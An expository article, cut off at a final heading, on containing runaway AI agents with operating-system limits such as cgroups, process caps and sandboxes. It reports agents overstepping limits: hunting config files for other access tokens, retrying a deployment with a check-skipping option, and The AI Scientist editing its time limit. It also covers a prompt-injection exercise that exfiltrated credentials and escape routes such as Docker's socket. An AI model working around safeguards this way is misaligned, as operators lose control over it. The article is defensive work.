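# Containing runaway autonomous agents with operating system resource and capability limits

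## Runaway agents and the four kinds of limit

An AI agent is a program that gives a task to a language model, carries out the action the model picks, feeds back the result and repeats until the model signals that the task is done. Companies now leave agents to write and test software unattended for hours. A runaway agent keeps acting beyond what its operator intended because of a fault, a bad instruction or its pursuit of the task. The operator contains it by setting limits on the program that restrict how much damage a bad choice by the model can do.

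Most of the tools for containing runaway agents are older than language models. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that they still apply because agents, like other software, read files, open network connections and start programs, all of which operating systems have long been able to restrict. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do, which it calls the blast radius. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage has grown because agents have more access. The company now routinely gives them enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have rejected a year earlier.

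### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then generates either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. For a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and in the basic loop it ends only when the model generates a message to the user instead of another call.

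The model only produces text, and the harness turns that text into a process, a running program with its own memory and identifying number. The kernel, the core of the operating system, divides memory and processor time among processes. To open a file or a network connection, a process must make a system call, which is a request that the kernel can refuse.

Containers and virtual machines both isolate processes. A container gives a group of processes their own view of files, network and other processes, while a virtual machine imitates a whole computer. UT Austin's *OS isolation* lecture slides rank the virtual machine as the stronger barrier because it boots its own kernel, whereas a container shares the kernel of the machine it runs on.

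Ke (2026), in *Quine*, built an agent that is just an ordinary process. A local program keeps the conversation and runs the commands requested by a remote model, which retains nothing between calls. An administrator can therefore slow, cap or kill the agent with standard system commands, without help from the agent's own software. However, Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, point out that a process carries no record of the goal it serves or of who delegated the work. The kernel can detect that a process deleted a file, but not whether the deletion was part of the job.

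### How an agent differs from a faulty program

When the kernel refuses a request from an ordinary faulty script, the script usually crashes or repeats the request. When it refuses a request from an agent, the error message becomes part of the prompt from which the model generates its next action. Much of an agent's usefulness comes from responding to errors this way, but it also leads the agent to try other methods when one is blocked.

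Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a second model, called a classifier, reviews risky actions by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, before they run. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and calls in a person, or ends the process if no one is present.

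Agents also differ from conventional programs in how they use permissions. Any program runs with the permissions of the user who starts it, but a conventional program's developer decides in advance what it will do with them. An agent chooses its actions as it runs, and many of those actions run code that someone else wrote. In an example from UT Austin, a teacher types one command to test a student's homework. The test software loads the student's file, so the student's code runs as the teacher and can read the teacher's login keys. An agent that runs an unfamiliar project's tests exposes its user in the same way.

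### Three ways an agent runs away

An agent can consume resources without limit. Trailor described an alert system that kept starting Claude processes to investigate failed health checks until more than 1,400 processes had taken nearly all of a machine's memory. The alert fired only ten times in thirteen hours, but each investigation made tool calls that triggered scripts, and some of the scripts started more Claude processes.

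Unbounded retries are a common cause of runaway agents. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan of the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could repeat costly steps with no effective limit. The researchers confirmed 68 such faults in 47 projects, under one percent of those scanned. The largest group, 17, were retries without a cap. The scan covered only loops visible in the source code, so it would miss an agent that makes no progress for some other reason. It also counted loops that could run away, whether or not any had.

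An agent can also do harm with an action it is allowed to take. Willison (2025) recorded a case in which Claude Code ran one deletion command that named three project folders and, by mistake, the user's entire home directory. The user had permission to delete those files, so the kernel had no basis for blocking the command. Repetition makes this worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a cluster runs its containers, before the classifier intervened.

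The last way an agent can run away is by working around an obstacle. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. In another, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent retried it with an option that skips the check. Both agents were still trying to finish their assigned tasks.

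Anthropic lists four causes of dangerous actions: overeagerness, mistakes about what an action will affect, prompt injection (instructions planted in text the agent reads), and a misaligned model with its own goal, which the company said it was not then seeing in practice. An operator often can't tell which of these is the cause while the agent is running, but limits on the process apply regardless. For example, a cap of 128 processes prevents the agent from starting a 129th.

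### Four limits

An operator has to decide how much of the system's resources the agent may use in total, how fast it may act, what it can reach, and how soon a person or a program can stop it.

A quota caps the total memory, processes, money or attempts an agent may use. On Linux, control groups (cgroups) let the kernel count and cap the resources used by a whole group of processes. A rate limit caps how much the agent may do per minute or per hour. The agent's reach depends on its sandbox, the environment that restricts which files, network destinations and system functions a program can use, and on the credentials and other permissions inside it. One strict way to grant a permission is through a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and gives specific rights to it. A kill mechanism is any means of stopping the program, from sending a signal to one process to withdrawing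 the program's credentials. It is measured by the time to stop, from the first harmful action to the last, including the time people take to notice and decide.

Simple arithmetic connects the four. Suppose an agent can take at most r harmful actions per minute, the time to stop is T minutes, a quota allows Q such actions in all, and no single action can do more than h of damage. Then

total damage ≤ h × min(Q, r × T).

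An agent that rents two cloud machines a minute for eight hours ends up with 960. A quota of 20 would hold it to 20, and stopping it after five minutes would leave it with 10. The formula adds up the damage from separate actions, so it fails if one action makes others more harmful, as when one stolen password exposes ten more. Still, it shows why an operator can't set one limit and ignore the others. A single command deleted the home directory, so r, T and Q hardly mattered in that case, and only a restriction on reach would have lowered h.

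A quota or a deadline can stop a slow runaway that few rate limits would catch. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers probed a set of agents for two weeks. One researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages, and the exchange went on for at least nine days. It used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), or fewer than 7,000 a day. The agents didn't always loop. When the same researcher asked one of them to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, it stopped after about three minutes.

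### Where the limit has to sit

A limit works only if the agent cannot alter or bypass its enforcement point, the component that checks an action and can refuse it. The idea goes back at least to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. Anderson's panel found that the computers of the day had controls meant to contain accidents. A hostile user who could run programs on such a machine could modify the operating system and suspend the controls. Security engineers call a mechanism that can withstand such a user a reference monitor. The US government's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, requires the monitor to be "tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to be subject to analysis and testing".

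Agents often fail the tamperproof requirement. Those that Shapira and colleagues tested could edit every file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions, and some had administrator rights. Such an agent could ignore or delete an instruction to "stop after twenty attempts". One agent announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but answered the next message each time because it had no way to mute itself.

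Gaps in coverage are harder to spot because a limit exists and looks sound. Hou and colleagues count a limit only if it covers the whole path that repeats. A cap of ten turns on an inner agent does not stop an outer loop from repeatedly relaunching that agent. They also do not count an exit that depends on the model's output, as in one project whose loop continued as long as the model kept generating web search requests. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) proposes one remedy, a shared retry allowance that further attempts cannot reset. Sandboxes can have gaps too. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies to Codex's own shell tool, while tools from outside servers have to supply their own protection.

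Anthropic found that standard, well-tested virtual machine software and system call filters held up across its products, while a network filter it had written itself failed.

Training, instructions and classifiers all lower the chance that an agent will attempt something harmful, and they can work well, but they don't stop everything. In a study that Anthropic commissioned of its own product, 1,053 paid testers caught a planted dangerous command 13.6 percent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands and let about one in nine through. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that told it to read cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude Code sent the credentials 24 times. The instruction came from the user, so the model's defences had nothing unusual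 to detect. An egress control, a rule on what network traffic may leave, would have blocked the transfer regardless of how the model interpreted the request.

Sharma and Shah conclude that software should treat a model's output as a proposal. A separate component should then decide whether to carry it out, using fixed rules so that the same request always gets the same decision.

### An agent left overnight

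A developer might go home and leave an agent to spend eight hours repairing the failing tests in a software project. This is now ordinary. According to Anthropic, the self-driving vehicle company Nuro runs research agents overnight and reviews their finished changes in the morning.

| What the agent holds | Why the task calls for it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A shell, which runs any command as the developer | Running tests and editing files | A test that never finishes, started again on each attempt, fills the memory; a careless deletion removes the developer's own files |
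| Access to a package mirror, a server with copies of public software libraries | Installing libraries the tests need | A failed download repeats thousands of times; a malicious library runs with the developer's permissions |
| A repository token, which lets it read and change the team's code | Saving the repairs | It deletes or overwrites colleagues' work; it "repairs" the tests by switching them off |
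| A cloud key, which controls rented machines and storage | Running tests that need a database or a larger machine | Machines keep running up charges; a test alters the live customer database |

One of these failures can cause another. If the mirror goes down at midnight, the agent might retry the download several hundred times, then look for another source and find a library with a similar name on a public site. The new library breaks more tests. One of those tests needs a database, and the cloud key gives the agent access to the live one. Each step is a plausible response to the error before it, and the developer's account has permission for all of them.

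An agent that makes one tool call every twenty seconds can make 1,440 calls in eight hours. The developer won't read the log until morning, so a runaway agent could keep going for most of the night unless a program stops it sooner.

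## Quotas on processes, memory and processor time

A fork bomb is a program that only starts copies of itself. It is named after fork, the Unix system call that creates a new process. If every copy starts one more copy in each round, one process becomes 2ⁿ processes after n rounds. Fifteen rounds give 32,768, which was for many years about the default limit on process IDs in Linux. Large modern machines allow roughly four million, which takes seven more rounds. At a hundredth of a second per round, all 22 rounds take less than a quarter of a second, too little time for anyone to respond.

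Once the process numbers run out, nobody can start a new program, even one to kill the existing processes. In 1988, copies of the Morris worm filled the process table of a computer at the University of Utah. An agent can create a fork bomb by accident, for instance by writing a test that runs the whole test suite, including itself.

### Limits on one process and on one user

Unix systems have long had resource limits for individual processes. Programs set them with the setrlimit system call, and users with the shell command ulimit. A process that requests more memory or open files than its limit allows gets an error. One that writes too large a file or uses too many seconds of processor time gets a signal, which ends the process unless the process handles it. Processor time also has a hard limit, at which the kernel kills the process outright.

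A child process inherits its parent's limits, but the kernel measures each process separately and starts the child's processor time from zero, so a per-process limit can't stop a fork bomb. Suppose every process may use 1 GB of memory and each copy needs only 2 MB. After fifteen doublings, the copies hold 64 GB between them, enough to exhaust most machines, while each uses only 0.2 percent of its limit. Similarly, a program with a ten-minute limit on processor time can start a fresh copy after nine minutes to continue its work.

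One Unix limit does count across processes, capping how many processes and threads (separate lines of execution within a process) a single user may have. Once the user reaches the limit, the kernel refuses to create more. That stops a fork bomb, but the overnight agent runs as the developer, so its processes count towards the same limit as the developer's editor, browser and terminal. If the agent uses up the allowance, the developer can't open a new terminal to stop it. The kernel also exempts administrators, so the limit doesn't restrain an agent that runs with administrator rights. Containers had a similar problem. According to a project note by the developer Aleksa Sarai on openSUSE's *Projects in the topic containers*, containing fork bombs in Docker, the most widely used container software, required either setting one global limit for all containers or restricting kernel memory, which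 he called impractical.

### Control groups

A control group lets the kernel count resource use for a chosen set of processes, regardless of which users own them. In version 2, the current design, the groups form a tree of directories. An administrator creates a group by making a directory, moves a process into it by writing the process number to one file, and sets a limit by writing a value to another. A new process starts in its parent's group, so a program can't leave the group by copying itself. A controller is the part of the kernel that manages one resource for these groups.

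A limit on a group of processes also applies to the groups below it. In an example from the Linux kernel documentation's *Process Number Controller*, an administrator limits a parent group to two processes and puts a shell in it. A command that needs two more processes fails. It still fails after the administrator moves the shell into a child group that has no limit of its own.

*cgroup: implement the PIDs subsystem*, by Sarai, is the version that Linux adopted. Each fork adds one to the count of the process's group and of every group above it. If any count exceeds its limit, the kernel reverses the additions and the fork returns an error, displayed as "Resource temporarily unavailable". A fork bomb in a group with a limit of 128 can therefore double at most seven times.

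Each controller has its own response when a group reaches a limit:

| Limit | What it caps | What the kernel does at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| pids.max | Processes and threads alive at one time | Refuses to create another |
| memory.high | Memory in use | Slows the group down and reclaims memory |
| memory.max | Memory in use | Reclaims what it can, then kills |
| cpu.max | Processor time in each short period | Pauses the group until the next period |
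| io.max | Bytes or operations per second on one disk | Delays further requests |
| File-system quota (separate from control groups) | Disk space | Refuses the write |

A new group has no process limit until someone sets one, and the limit applies only to future forks. If an administrator lowers it below the number of processes already running, or moves extra processes in, the kernel leaves them all alive and refuses new ones. The kernel developer Frederic Weisbecker used this behavior in an earlier design, and pointed out that with a limit of zero, a fork bomb can't create new copies faster than an administrator kills the old ones (Weisbecker, 2012).

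Memory has two limits because a sudden kill is often worse than a delay. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) explains that crossing memory.high makes the kernel try to reclaim memory from the group but never triggers the out-of-memory killer, the part of the kernel that ends processes to free memory. Crossing memory.max does trigger it if the kernel can't reclaim enough. By default, the killer ends one process in the group, usually a large one. Setting memory.oom.group makes it end the whole group, so that the remaining processes don't carry on in a half-working state. Neither limit covers swap, the disk space to which the kernel moves memory that programs aren't using. Swap has its own limit, and without it a group's excess memory can move to disk.

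The processor limit takes two numbers, both in microseconds: the processor time a group may use and the period over which that time is measured. A setting of 200000 and 100000 allows 200 milliseconds of processor time in every 100 milliseconds, the equivalent of two processors in constant use. A group that uses up its allowance early waits for the next period. Kernel developers call the first number a quota, but it works as a rate limit because the allowance renews every period. At this setting, a group can still use sixteen hours of processor time in eight hours. To cap the total, an operator needs a supervisor, a separate program that reads the group's running count of processor time and ends the job.

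Control groups can also limit how fast an agent writes to disk, but not how much disk space it uses. If the io.max setting holds a group to 20 MB per second on a given disk, an agent in that group can still write 576 GB in eight hours. To limit disk space, an administrator has to use the file system's own quotas or give the agent a separate volume of fixed size, where writes fail once the volume is full.

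### How Linux came to count processes

Linux added a limit on the number of processes in a group in 2015, after four years of argument about whether the process count deserved its own limit. *Add a task counter subsystem* (Weisbecker, 2011) proposed a group-wide version of the per-user process limit to contain fork bombs. Morton (2011), one of the most senior kernel maintainers, replied that such a complex change needed significant benefits for users, and that the only benefit he could see was containing fork bombs.

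The alternative was to cap kernel memory. Every process needs some kernel memory for its own bookkeeping, so the cap also limits the number of processes. Johannes Weiner, who worked on the memory controller, suggested this when Weisbecker (2012) asked in *Merge task counter into memcg* whether to build the process count into that controller.

Tejun Heo, who maintained control groups, took the same position three years later in the thread on a new proposal, *add nproc cgroup subsystem* (Sarai, 2015). Heo wanted controllers only for fundamental resources such as memory, and asked whether open files and pipe buffers would be next. He also doubted that refusing a fork did any good. If a program was already misbehaving, he wrote, the refusal was "just adding another variation to the misbehavior". Tim Hockin, an engineer at Google, answered that his team had enforced such limits internally for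 more than three years and that the limits had made its container system much more stable.

Austin Hemmelgarn swayed Heo with an argument about recovery. Process numbers can run out while a machine still has plenty of memory. An administrator then can't start the kill command and, unless a shell with a built-in version is already open, can only wait or restart the machine. Heo called this a much more valid argument. He estimated that four million processes would take some tens of gigabytes of kernel memory, which was no longer an unusual amount, so a sensible memory limit might never be reached. Sarai gave the same reason for the controller in the final patch.

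Peter Zijlstra, another kernel developer, pointed out that Sarai's first version of the code checked the limit too late, after the new process had become visible to the rest of the system. Sarai moved the check earlier, to a point where the kernel could still cancel the process's creation cleanly. Heo accepted the documentation for kernel version 4.3 in July 2015, according to the mailing-list thread on Sarai (2015), *Add documentation for the PIDs controller*.

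The controller still counts only processes that are alive at the same time, a gap that its critics and supporters mostly passed over. A program that keeps exiting and restarting can therefore create any number of processes. In November 2015 Kellermann proposed a second limit that would go down with every successful fork and not recover when processes ended. The controller's documentation lists no such limit today. An agent that runs one failing command after another all night may start tens of thousands of processes with only a handful alive at once.

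### A configuration for the overnight agent

UT Austin's lecture slides include a small configuration for running an unfamiliar project's tests: 1 GB of memory, 128 processes, 2 GB of scratch space, no network and a ten-minute deadline. The overnight agent needs more room. A working project's tests can briefly need several gigabytes, and the harness has to survive whatever the tests do. One arrangement keeps the harness and the commands it runs in separate groups under a common parent:

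```
night/pids.max                256
night/memory.max              6G
night/tools/pids.max          128
night/tools/memory.high       3G
night/tools/memory.max        4G
night/tools/memory.swap.max   0
night/tools/memory.oom.group  1
night/tools/cpu.max           200000 100000
night/tools/io.max            8:0 wbps=20000000
```

The harness runs in a sibling group, night/harness, and a launcher starts every command in night/tools. The last line caps writes to one disk, which Linux identifies as 8:0, at 20 MB per second. Scratch files go on a separate 20 GB volume. A supervisor outside these groups ends any command after ten minutes and the whole session after eight hours.

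The scratch volume is on disk because Linux charges files in an in-memory file system, such as UT Austin's scratch space, to the group's memory limit. With swap turned off, a job capped at 1 GB of memory would hit that cap long before it filled 2 GB of in-memory scratch space. Killing the job's processes wouldn't necessarily free the space, because the files can remain after the processes exit.

These limits work only if the agent can't change them. An administrator account must own the group's files, and the agent must run under a different account. The agent also must not have access to services that will start programs for it. UT Austin's slides contrast the restricted container with one that has access to the host's entire disk and Docker's control socket, the channel through which programs send Docker commands. An agent with access to that socket could have Docker start a new container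 outside the night group, with no limits.

Suppose the agent adds two tests that each launch the full test suite, and the test runner runs them in parallel. Every run then starts two more and waits for them. Counting one process per run, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 127 processes after six rounds. The kernel permits one more and refuses the rest.

If each copy uses more than 32 MB, the group may run out of its 4 GB of memory before it reaches 128 processes. At 50 MB each, the group crosses memory.high at the 62nd process and slows down. At about the 82nd, it reaches memory.max, and the kernel kills everything in night/tools because memory.oom.group is set. Without that setting, the kernel would kill one process at a time, and the surviving copies could start replacements.

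If the copies are smaller than 32 MB, reaching the limit doesn't kill any processes. Some runs fail because they can't start their copies, but others replace them, so the group stays close to 128 processes until the deadline. In ten minutes, the group can use at most twenty minutes of processor time and write at most 12 GB. The supervisor then kills the group. The harness has its own memory and processes, so it can still pass the result to the model.

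That result needs to identify the limit that ended the run. UT Austin's supervisor issues what the slides call a receipt. The example receipt records a kill signal, one out-of-memory kill and a peak of 1 GB, which shows that the job hit its memory limit rather than just failing its tests. For the process limit, the kernel counts refused forks in pids.events. Without this information, the model gets pages of scattered "temporarily unavailable" errors, and the word "temporarily" could encourage it to try again. Heo's objection applies here in a new form, because the refusal protects the machine but the agent still has to do something next. If each run takes ten minutes, it could launch the same suite six times an hour for the rest of the night.

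### The AI Scientist

In 2024, a research agent called The AI Scientist ran into several of these problems. The Tokyo company Sakana AI built it with academic partners. The agent generated ideas for machine-learning research, edited a starting program to test each idea, ran the experiments and wrote a paper about the results. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) states that the system had minimal sandboxing and describes the problems that followed.

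In one run, the agent added code to its experiment file that relaunched the program, and Python processes multiplied until a person intervened. The agent's stated purpose was to start the next experiment automatically when the current one finished. In another run, it saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model in training, after every update, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments exceeded the researchers' time limit, the agent sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

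A group limit on processes would have bounded the relaunching without anyone watching. A fixed-size volume would have stopped the checkpoints, while a limit on write speed alone would only have spread them over a longer time. The length of the time limit mattered less than where it was set, because the deadline has to belong to a separate process that the agent can't change. Lu and colleagues recommended running the system in a container with restricted internet access and a storage limit.

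They also reported a benefit of the loose arrangement. They had forgotten to create an output folder in one of their templates, and the AI Scientist fixed the error in every successful run. The same ability to fix errors led to the edits meant to lengthen the time limit. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), who include two of the AI Scientist's creators, collected 26 cases of AI systems finding unexpected solutions in *AI Finds A Way*. They argue that people leave many constraints unstated because another person would respect them, whereas an AI agent is bound only by those that someone has implemented.

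Later research agents have more explicit limits, mostly on time. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), which covers newer versions of the AI Scientist, lists a limit of two hours per experiment and four retries after an error for the version that starts from a human-written template. *CodeScientist* (2025) allowed 90 minutes for each round of debugging and six hours in total. In *ScienceClaw* (2026), generated code runs in a separate process with its own working folder and time limit.

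*Closing the empirical loop* (2025), which describes agents that carry out studies with human participants, offers the most direct answer to the problem of the edited deadline. Its coding agent sets its own time limit because some statistical models take long to fit, but a fixed ceiling denies it the unrestricted control that caused trouble in 2024. The system also monitors the storage the agent's code uses and enforces a hard limit on it.

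A deadline doesn't replace a process limit, though. A fork bomb that fills a machine in a quarter of a second does so almost two hours before a 7,200-second limit expires. If the program that enforces the deadline has to start a new process to kill the job, it may not be able to.

### Work that the kernel charges to nobody

A group limit restricts only the work that the kernel charges to the group. When a program saves a file, the kernel usually keeps the data in memory and writes it to disk later from a kernel thread. When a network packet arrives, the kernel interrupts whatever is running to handle it. In both cases, the kernel may charge work done for one container to another group or to none.

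In *Houdini's Escape*, a paper presented at the ACM's computer security conference in 2019, Gao and colleagues measured containers that used up to about 200 times the processor time their limits allowed. Some programs in neighbouring containers lost as much as 95 percent of their performance. These figures come from deliberate attacks, so they show how far the accounting could fail but are little guide to how often it does. A runaway test suite is unlikely to do as much damage by chance, but an agent that writes large files or crashes programs thousands of times will cause some uncharged work without trying to evade its limits.

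Kernel developers have closed some of these gaps. Version 2 of control groups links the memory and disk controllers, so the kernel can charge delayed writes to the group that produced the data. This works on file systems that support it, including ext4, XFS and Btrfs. On others, the kernel charges delayed writes to the root group, where no limit applies. Most Linux distributions made version 2 their default only after the 2019 paper. In 2021, developers made the kernel charge traffic through a loop device, a file that acts as a disk, to the group that issued it. They also made the helper threads behind io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing, part of the program that uses them, so its group's limits apply to them too.

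Other kernel work remains hard to assign to a group, including much of the handling of incoming network traffic. Similar gaps exist outside the kernel. If an agent sends a heavy query to a database server on the same machine, the kernel counts the work against the server's group rather than the agent's.

A virtual machine narrows the gap because it has its own kernel. Most of the work that kernel does for the agent uses the virtual machine's fixed share of processors and memory, even if it isn't charged to the right group. The host still handles some disk and network traffic for the virtual machine. The developer can reduce the remaining risk by running the overnight agent on a machine that does nothing else important, where uncharged work mainly slows down the agent.

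## How quotas fit the way agents use a machine

To set a memory limit, an operator has to know roughly how much memory the work needs. In *Reimagining Memory Cgroup (memcg_ext)*, a proposal to redesign Linux's memory limits, Butt (2026) observes that program owners rarely know this and set their limits too high as a result. Coding agents make the estimate even harder, because a single test run can increase an agent's memory use more than tenfold for only a second or two.

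### What coding agents use

Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code on tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark of problems drawn from real software projects. They made 144 runs, 111 with the model GLM-4.7-Flash and 33 with Claude Haiku 4.5 on a subset of the same tasks. Each run had its own container with no resource limits, on a machine with 24 cores and 128 GB of memory. They recorded processor and memory use once a second.

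Most of the time the agents used little memory or processor time. The harness held about 185 MB, and average processor use was 8 to 13 percent of a single core. Tool calls raised memory use to between 500 MB and 2 GB in bursts of one to two seconds, and in the sharpest case it changed by 2.9 GB within a second. In the Haiku runs, tool calls took up 28.5 percent of the time but contained 98.5 percent of the bursts above 300 MB. The pattern was weaker with GLM, where tool calls took up 36 percent of the time and contained 67 percent of the bursts.

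The size of a memory burst depended on the command. Git commands averaged 13.5 MB, while the larger test runs added 518 MB with Haiku. Peak memory had almost no relation to the length of the conversation or the amount of text the model generated. Three runs of the same task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions.

Nearly every run also contained retries, which the study defines as three or more consecutive shell calls with the same test command. They appeared in 28 of the 33 Haiku runs and 108 of the 111 GLM runs, and the longest series had 56 calls. GLM spent a fifth of its running time on them. Some retries are ordinary work, since programmers also rerun their tests after every change. But the retries left up to 502 MB of memory unreleased, so a memory limit high enough for the first attempt may kill a later one.

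Sampling once a second can miss the peak of a burst that lasts only a second or two, so the true peaks may be higher. The study also covers a single harness, and half its runs finished within about eight minutes, so other agents may behave differently. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for running many agents on one machine, traced two tasks in which memory stayed occupied between bursts of processor use.

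### The trouble with a fixed cap

The most extreme task in the study came from pydicom, a medical imaging library. The agent averaged 264 MB of memory and peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times its average.

Capping each agent's memory at its peak use leaves about 93 percent of that memory idle on average. A machine with 128 GB could reserve enough memory for about 32 such agents, although nearly 500 would fit at their average use. That waste matters to a company running thousands of agents, though not to a developer running one on a spare machine. When Li and colleagues ran three OpenAI models on a benchmark of command-line tasks, processors and memory made up 16 to 74 percent of the total cost, depending on the model.

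A memory cap near average use, say 300 MB, fails as soon as the tests start. The harness already takes up most of that allowance, so the kernel soon runs out of memory to reclaim and starts killing processes. If it kills the harness, the conversation held in memory is lost. A new run has to start from the beginning, and starting the container and the agent took 31 to 48 percent of the total time in the study. The new run may also take a different route and fail where the first would have succeeded.

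This loss can be avoided, though Zheng and colleagues treat it as unavoidable. The out-of-memory killer is more likely to terminate a test suite using 4 GB than a 185 MB harness. An operator can also put the harness in a separate group, as in the overnight configuration, or save a sandbox's state and restore it later, as Li and colleagues do.

When the softer limit, memory.high, covers a whole container, the kernel slows down both the harness and the test suite because it doesn't distinguish between their memory.

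The pydicom task would barely have fit within the overnight agent's limits. Excluding the harness, the task's commands peaked at about 3,830 MB, above the group's memory.high of 3 GB but below its memory.max of 4 GB. Another 502 MB left over from retries would have taken the total past 4 GB.

Cloud platforms mostly use fixed caps. *TenonAgent* (2026) notes that Kubernetes, the most common software for managing containers, applies static limits that last as long as the agent's workflow. Some operators save money by promising more resources than their machines have. DeepSeek's platform, described in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), accepts a new sandbox whenever measured use leaves room, so the sandboxes' memory limits can add up to more than the machine's memory. This weakens the quotas as containment, because several agents can together exhaust the machine while each stays within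 its own limit.

Another option is a program that watches memory use and adjusts the cap. Zheng and colleagues object that such a program needs tens of milliseconds to respond, by which time the burst has passed or the kernel has intervened. This argument is strong against cluster tools that take minutes to respond, but weaker against a program running on the same machine. At 3 GB per second, the fastest change in the study, a burst grows by about 150 MB in 50 milliseconds, so a margin of a few hundred megabytes would absorb it.

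### A limit for each tool call

AgentCgroup, a control system built by Zheng and colleagues, gives every command its own control group inside the agent's group. A wrapper around the shell intercepts each command, creates a group and moves the command into it. When the command ends, the wrapper records its peak memory and running time, then removes the group. A test suite can therefore have a memory limit of several gigabytes while a Git command gets a small one.

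The agent can help choose the limit by declaring a high or low need for memory before a command. The wrapper then sets memory.high for that call to match. A runaway agent could declare a high need every time, but the overall limit on its group would still apply.

When memory runs short, AgentCgroup first delays the memory requests of low-priority commands. If that isn't enough, it freezes the commands, so their processes stop running but stay in memory and can resume later. Small programs loaded into the kernel, called eBPF or BPF programs, make these decisions without waiting for an outside monitor.

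Slowing and freezing commands also have drawbacks. A frozen command keeps its memory unless the kernel can move it to swap, so freezing helps only if something else on the machine finishes and frees some. When an overnight agent is alone on its machine, there may be nothing else to finish. Slowing one thread can also delay others. Butt reports that in Meta's data centres, threads have stalled while the kernel reclaimed memory, and because they held shared locks, every thread waiting for those locks stalled as well.

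If the kernel kills a command anyway, or the delays become too long for it to make useful progress, the wrapper adds a plain-language message to the command's error output. The message can give the peak memory use and suggest a smaller job. The model reads it along with the rest of the output and might then run one test file at a time.

Separate groups would be especially useful where several users' requests share a container. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) describes this kind of sharing in agents that search the web, where a cap on the whole container can't show which request caused a burst. A tool that bypasses the shell wrapper gets no group of its own, so only the overall limit applies to it. A fresh limit for each call also doesn't restrain repetition. All 56 test runs in the longest series could have stayed within their limits, and only a budget on steps would have cut the series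 short.

### The test and the missing kernel patches

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentCgroup by replaying three recorded memory traces, one high priority and two low priority, at fifty times their original speed. Together the traces needed about 1,233 MB but had only 1,100 MB available. Without AgentCgroup, the kernel killed one of the low-priority processes, and two of the three survived. With it, all three finished, with 239 delays, and the high-priority one took 2.8 percent longer.

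A second test, with 1,300 MB, measured how long the high-priority process waited for memory. AgentCgroup cut the 95th-percentile wait from 71 to 50 milliseconds, or 29 percent.

The survival figures amount to one process out of three, in a shortage of about 11 percent. Delaying other commands wouldn't save a command that needed more than the whole machine had. The test supports the use of delays, but it replayed a trace without running a model, so it didn't test the agent's part of the design, which is to declare needs and read error messages.

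The prototype also needs a modified kernel, because the hooks its BPF programs use to delay memory requests come from a set of proposed patches. In *mm*, Zhu posted the seventh version in May 2026, still as a request for comments. It renamed the delay hook and extended its behaviour. Michal Hocko of SUSE asked why a program couldn't change the existing settings as conditions changed. Zhu answered that cluster software often manages those settings already, and a second program writing to them could conflict with it. Hocko also asked how the kernel would charge a group for the work of reclaiming its memory in the background, which is a version of the accounting gap in *Houdini's Escape*. Zhu suggested a separate worker for each group but wasn't sure it was the right direction.

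Similar proposals have stalled too. *Controlling memory management with BPF* (Corbet, 2026), an article for the Linux news site LWN, reports on a developers' summit. Roman Gushchin, who wrote some of the code in Zhu's patches, said there that none of the many BPF interfaces proposed for memory management had entered the mainline kernel. He thought safety was the hardest problem, since a faulty program could leave a machine unable to reclaim memory at all. The most important obstacle was that developers didn't want to commit to supporting the hooks indefinitely.

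Much of AgentCgroup works without the patches, and only the custom delays need them. An ordinary Linux kernel already lets a launcher create a group for each command, set its memory.high, freeze it and read its peak memory. The launcher can also write the error message.

### Delaying the call instead

Li and colleagues criticise AgentCgroup for slowing commands down too much. Agents increasingly run experiments and act on the timings, and a program that requests ten cores but gets six looks slower than it is, so the agent may discard a good change. Similarly, if a healthy test suite runs past its ten-minute deadline because the kernel is throttling it, the overnight agent may try to "repair" code that works.

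TideSand avoids this by making the agent wait before the command starts. The agent's requests to the model pass through a proxy. When the model's response contains a shell command, the proxy holds the response until the machine has enough free capacity. To estimate how much processor time the command will need, TideSand takes the highest peak among the sandbox's last three demanding calls. If that peak is at least half of the sandbox's limit, TideSand reserves the full limit.

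Zheng and colleagues had argued that an agent's history predicts its needs poorly. Much of their evidence compares different tasks or separate runs, but they also found that memory can grow unpredictably within a single run as retries accumulate. TideSand bases its estimates on recent calls in the same run, so they can be wrong. In case they are, it saves the state of selected sandboxes before a command, and if the machine becomes overloaded, it shuts some of them down and reruns their commands later. With live agents on six combinations of model and workload, TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as much work as a system that reserved every sandbox's full allocation, while keeping the commands' results and timings close to those of an uncrowded machine.

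The fallback suits commands whose effects stay inside the sandbox. Restoring a saved state doesn't undo a request already sent, so repeating a command that rents a cloud machine could rent a second one.

### Telling the agent about the limit

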